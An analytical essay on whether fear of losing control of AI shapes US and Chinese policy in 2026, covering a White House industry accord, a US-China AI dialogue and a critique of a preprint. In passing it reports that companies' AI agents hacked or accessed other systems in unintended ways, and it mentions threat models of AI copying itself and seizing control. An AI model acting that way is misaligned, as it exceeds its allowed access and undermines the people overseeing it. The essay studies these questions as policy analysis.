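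A president who believed in that lead and took loss of control seriously would therefore have reason to slow down alone. If he thought racing and winning carried only a 5% chance of catastrophe, instead of the model's 15%, and racing still gained the same speed, *C* would have to be above about 6.9 for him to pause. At 1% he would almost never pause. So either Trump thinks catastrophe is very unlikely or he doesn't believe the lead is as safe as he claims. His description of AI as almost completely good suggests that he thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. But presidents exaggerate leads, and the model leaves out the trillions of dollars.

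His government has shown that it can restrain an AI company. In the summer of 2026 it pressed Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* describes this as a response to a hacking incident linked to China. The government acted quickly, and a leading American company lost business. Perceived danger very likely caused this decision, but in officials' eyes the danger was what China might do with American AI. They restricted the use of two finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones.

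### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump announced the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Technical controls during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
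- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

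Concern about the summer's incidents probably influenced the accord. Its clause on hacking describes almost exactly what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done, and the government had signed nothing comparable before the incidents.

The break-in probably determined what the accord covers, but other motives do more to explain why it is voluntary. Vice President Vance promoted it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies that had just suffered embarrassing accidents could expect Congress to write something stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord added little to what they were planning to do anyway. It came five weeks before the midterm elections, when most voters told pollsters that AI companies weren't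 careful enough.

Business Standard notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, both large gaps. Each company can choose who examines it and how, at least until they settle on shared standards. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, and a future Congress could cite that statement.

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. It began work in the middle of the month with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027. The Force also told AI companies to report incidents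 and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The warning concerns oversight, and its language is firmer than what Trump's government used in 2025.

### The dialogue with China

The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI two months before the break-in, so it can't have prompted them. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, with results that Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls modest. The dialogue's main success came that November, when Biden and Xi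 agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

By May 2026 AI had become much better at hacking. On the eve of Trump's visit, the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale attacks on American banks. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs. This case therefore supports the idea that perceived danger shapes what states do, as long as the danger is misuse.

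The break-in may have widened the agenda. The first round took place in September within wider trade consultations, and China's state news agency called it candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi then agreed on a further round by November and on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. These topics are closer to loss of control than anything the two governments had publicly discussed in May. But diplomats usually add topics as talks go on, so the agenda might have widened without the break-in.

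Both leaders also wanted good relations for the sake of trade, and an AI dialogue gave them something pleasant to announce. This is a serious alternative explanation for the dialogue. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said that farm trade would have been much easier to advance than AI. If the leaders had only wanted an announcement, they could have chosen farm trade instead, though agreeing to talk again requires little of either leader on any subject.

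Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

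The understanding mostly addresses passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions over to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay in human hands. A general who approves whatever the computer suggests would still count as "involved". Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep even the narrower promise. The Soviet Union built a system to automate the decision to launch, and a weak state that fears a first strike may be tempted to do the same.

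"We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting, and he said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He called Chinese models dangerous because hackers were using them, and argued that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He perceives a danger from AI and concludes from it that the United States should go faster. In the race model, fear of what a rival could do with AI that it controls raises *W*, the advantage of winning, while fear that AI could escape control, whichever country built it, raises *C*.

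### What had come of them by December

On 3 December, nine weeks after the accord, US officials met its signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Internal team and external auditor at each company** | Due by 31 December |
| **Process for monitoring whether models enter systems unexpectedly** | Companies to announce it by 31 December |
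| **Minimum standards for internal controls** | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| **Review by an independent board committee** | Companies "will aim" to hold it by 31 January 2027 |
| **US-China channel for serious incidents** | Agreed in September |
| **People involved in major military decisions** | Spoken agreement only |

The deadlines do not require anyone to delay a model, but they make it possible to check in February whether a company has done what it promised. Most open letters have not allowed such a check. A company that misses a deadline will face embarrassment and perhaps an angry complaint.

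The dialogue moved more slowly. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, had led the first round with Bessent and that the second would take place on 27 November. In July Paul Triolo, a consultant who studies Chinese technology policy, had expected the two sides to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Until they agree on which models are dangerous, they are a long way from counting each other's chips. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

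Competition continued alongside the talks. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected. After the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and also that "whoever wins SI wins".

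### What Beijing says and does

Chinese officials have talked about keeping control of AI for longer than most. A government committee's 2021 ethical norms already included the demand that AI stay under human control, as did the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. The demand was at least five years old when Xi repeated it in Shenzhen, so although he may have been sincere, his remark doesn't show that he had become more concerned. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also describe technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, which is a separate concern.

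Other statements go beyond the formula. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, compared AI to a car that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In April, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The September 2024 framework describes AI that copies itself, acquires resources and competes with people for control. This suggests that someone in the Chinese system has read the same arguments as Sunak.

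The government also promoted AI development. In the same month as Ding's speech, it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and in August 2025 it began its "AI Plus" campaign to spread the technology through the economy. Ding's comparison allows for both caution and speed, since good brakes give a driver reason to go faster.

China's offers of cooperation can also be read in two ways. In July 2025, three days after Washington published its plan for winning the race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China may have proposed it because it feared losing control of AI, or because it saw the United States leaving a gap and wanted other countries to look to Beijing for leadership. The timing favours the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first.

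Some analysts think Chinese concern about AI really did grow in 2026. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, describes a shift from scepticism to worry about powerful AI agents. Beijing fears that American companies will develop strong cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. This gives it a reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. But it also sees agents as a chance to leap ahead, so the contributor expects stricter rules and faster deployment at the same time.

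On this account, concern rose before China agreed to talk, which meets the first condition. But the concern was about America's AI, so rivalry explains the decision at least as well as fear of the technology does. Bessent, on the American side, describes the danger in the same way. Each government fears what the other's models might do and wants to be strong enough to cope.

China does oversee its AI companies more strictly than the United States in one respect. Since 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, which can delay a launch. The main purpose is to stop chatbots from producing content the Communist Party objects to. The requirement shows that a government can make AI companies wait when it fears something enough.

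### Is perceived danger "a concrete driver of state policy"?

Roussel and colleagues claim that expert warnings "triggered rapid political action" and that the perceived cost of loss of control is "a concrete driver of state policy". They cite Biden's order, the Bletchley Declaration, the safety institutes and the Seoul network. They have a good case for Britain in 2023 and a partial one for the United States, since Biden was alarmed and his order named deception and evasion of control. They don't try to rule out other causes, such as ChatGPT's sudden fame or plans that officials had already made.

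Their argument is also partly circular. They list government actions, such as summits, along with expert statements and polls, as signs that the perceived danger is rising, and then treat the same actions as proof that perceived danger moves governments. To avoid this, they would need a separate measure of what leaders believed, such as private briefings or a survey of ministers, taken before the decisions.

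The preprint also handles dates poorly. It describes a progression "from expert alarm in 2023 to institutional buildout by 2025", but its latest example is the Seoul summit of May 2024. It lists the Bletchley Declaration under February 2025, which is just the date on the government web page that Roussel and colleagues consulted. They finished in May 2026 but don't mention that Trump had revoked the order at the top of their list well over a year earlier. A reader would think that concern and policy had risen together for three years, when the most important government in the race had changed direction halfway through.

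Roussel and colleagues could fairly reply that events in the months after their preprint supported their argument. A president who had dismissed the alarm signed an accord about rogue models, told companies to report incidents and agreed on a warning channel with China. Those decisions should count in their favour if the American reversal of 2025 counts against them, but they support a smaller claim than the one Roussel and colleagues make. Perceived danger influenced what governments chose to inspect and discuss, and its influence was greater after people had seen something go wrong.

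A moratorium would slow AI development, but nearly all the evidence suggests that leaders' worries have not led governments to do so. Biden, Sunak, von der Leyen, Trump and Xi have differed greatly in how worried they sounded, but none had made companies at home slow the development of more capable AI for fear of losing control of it.
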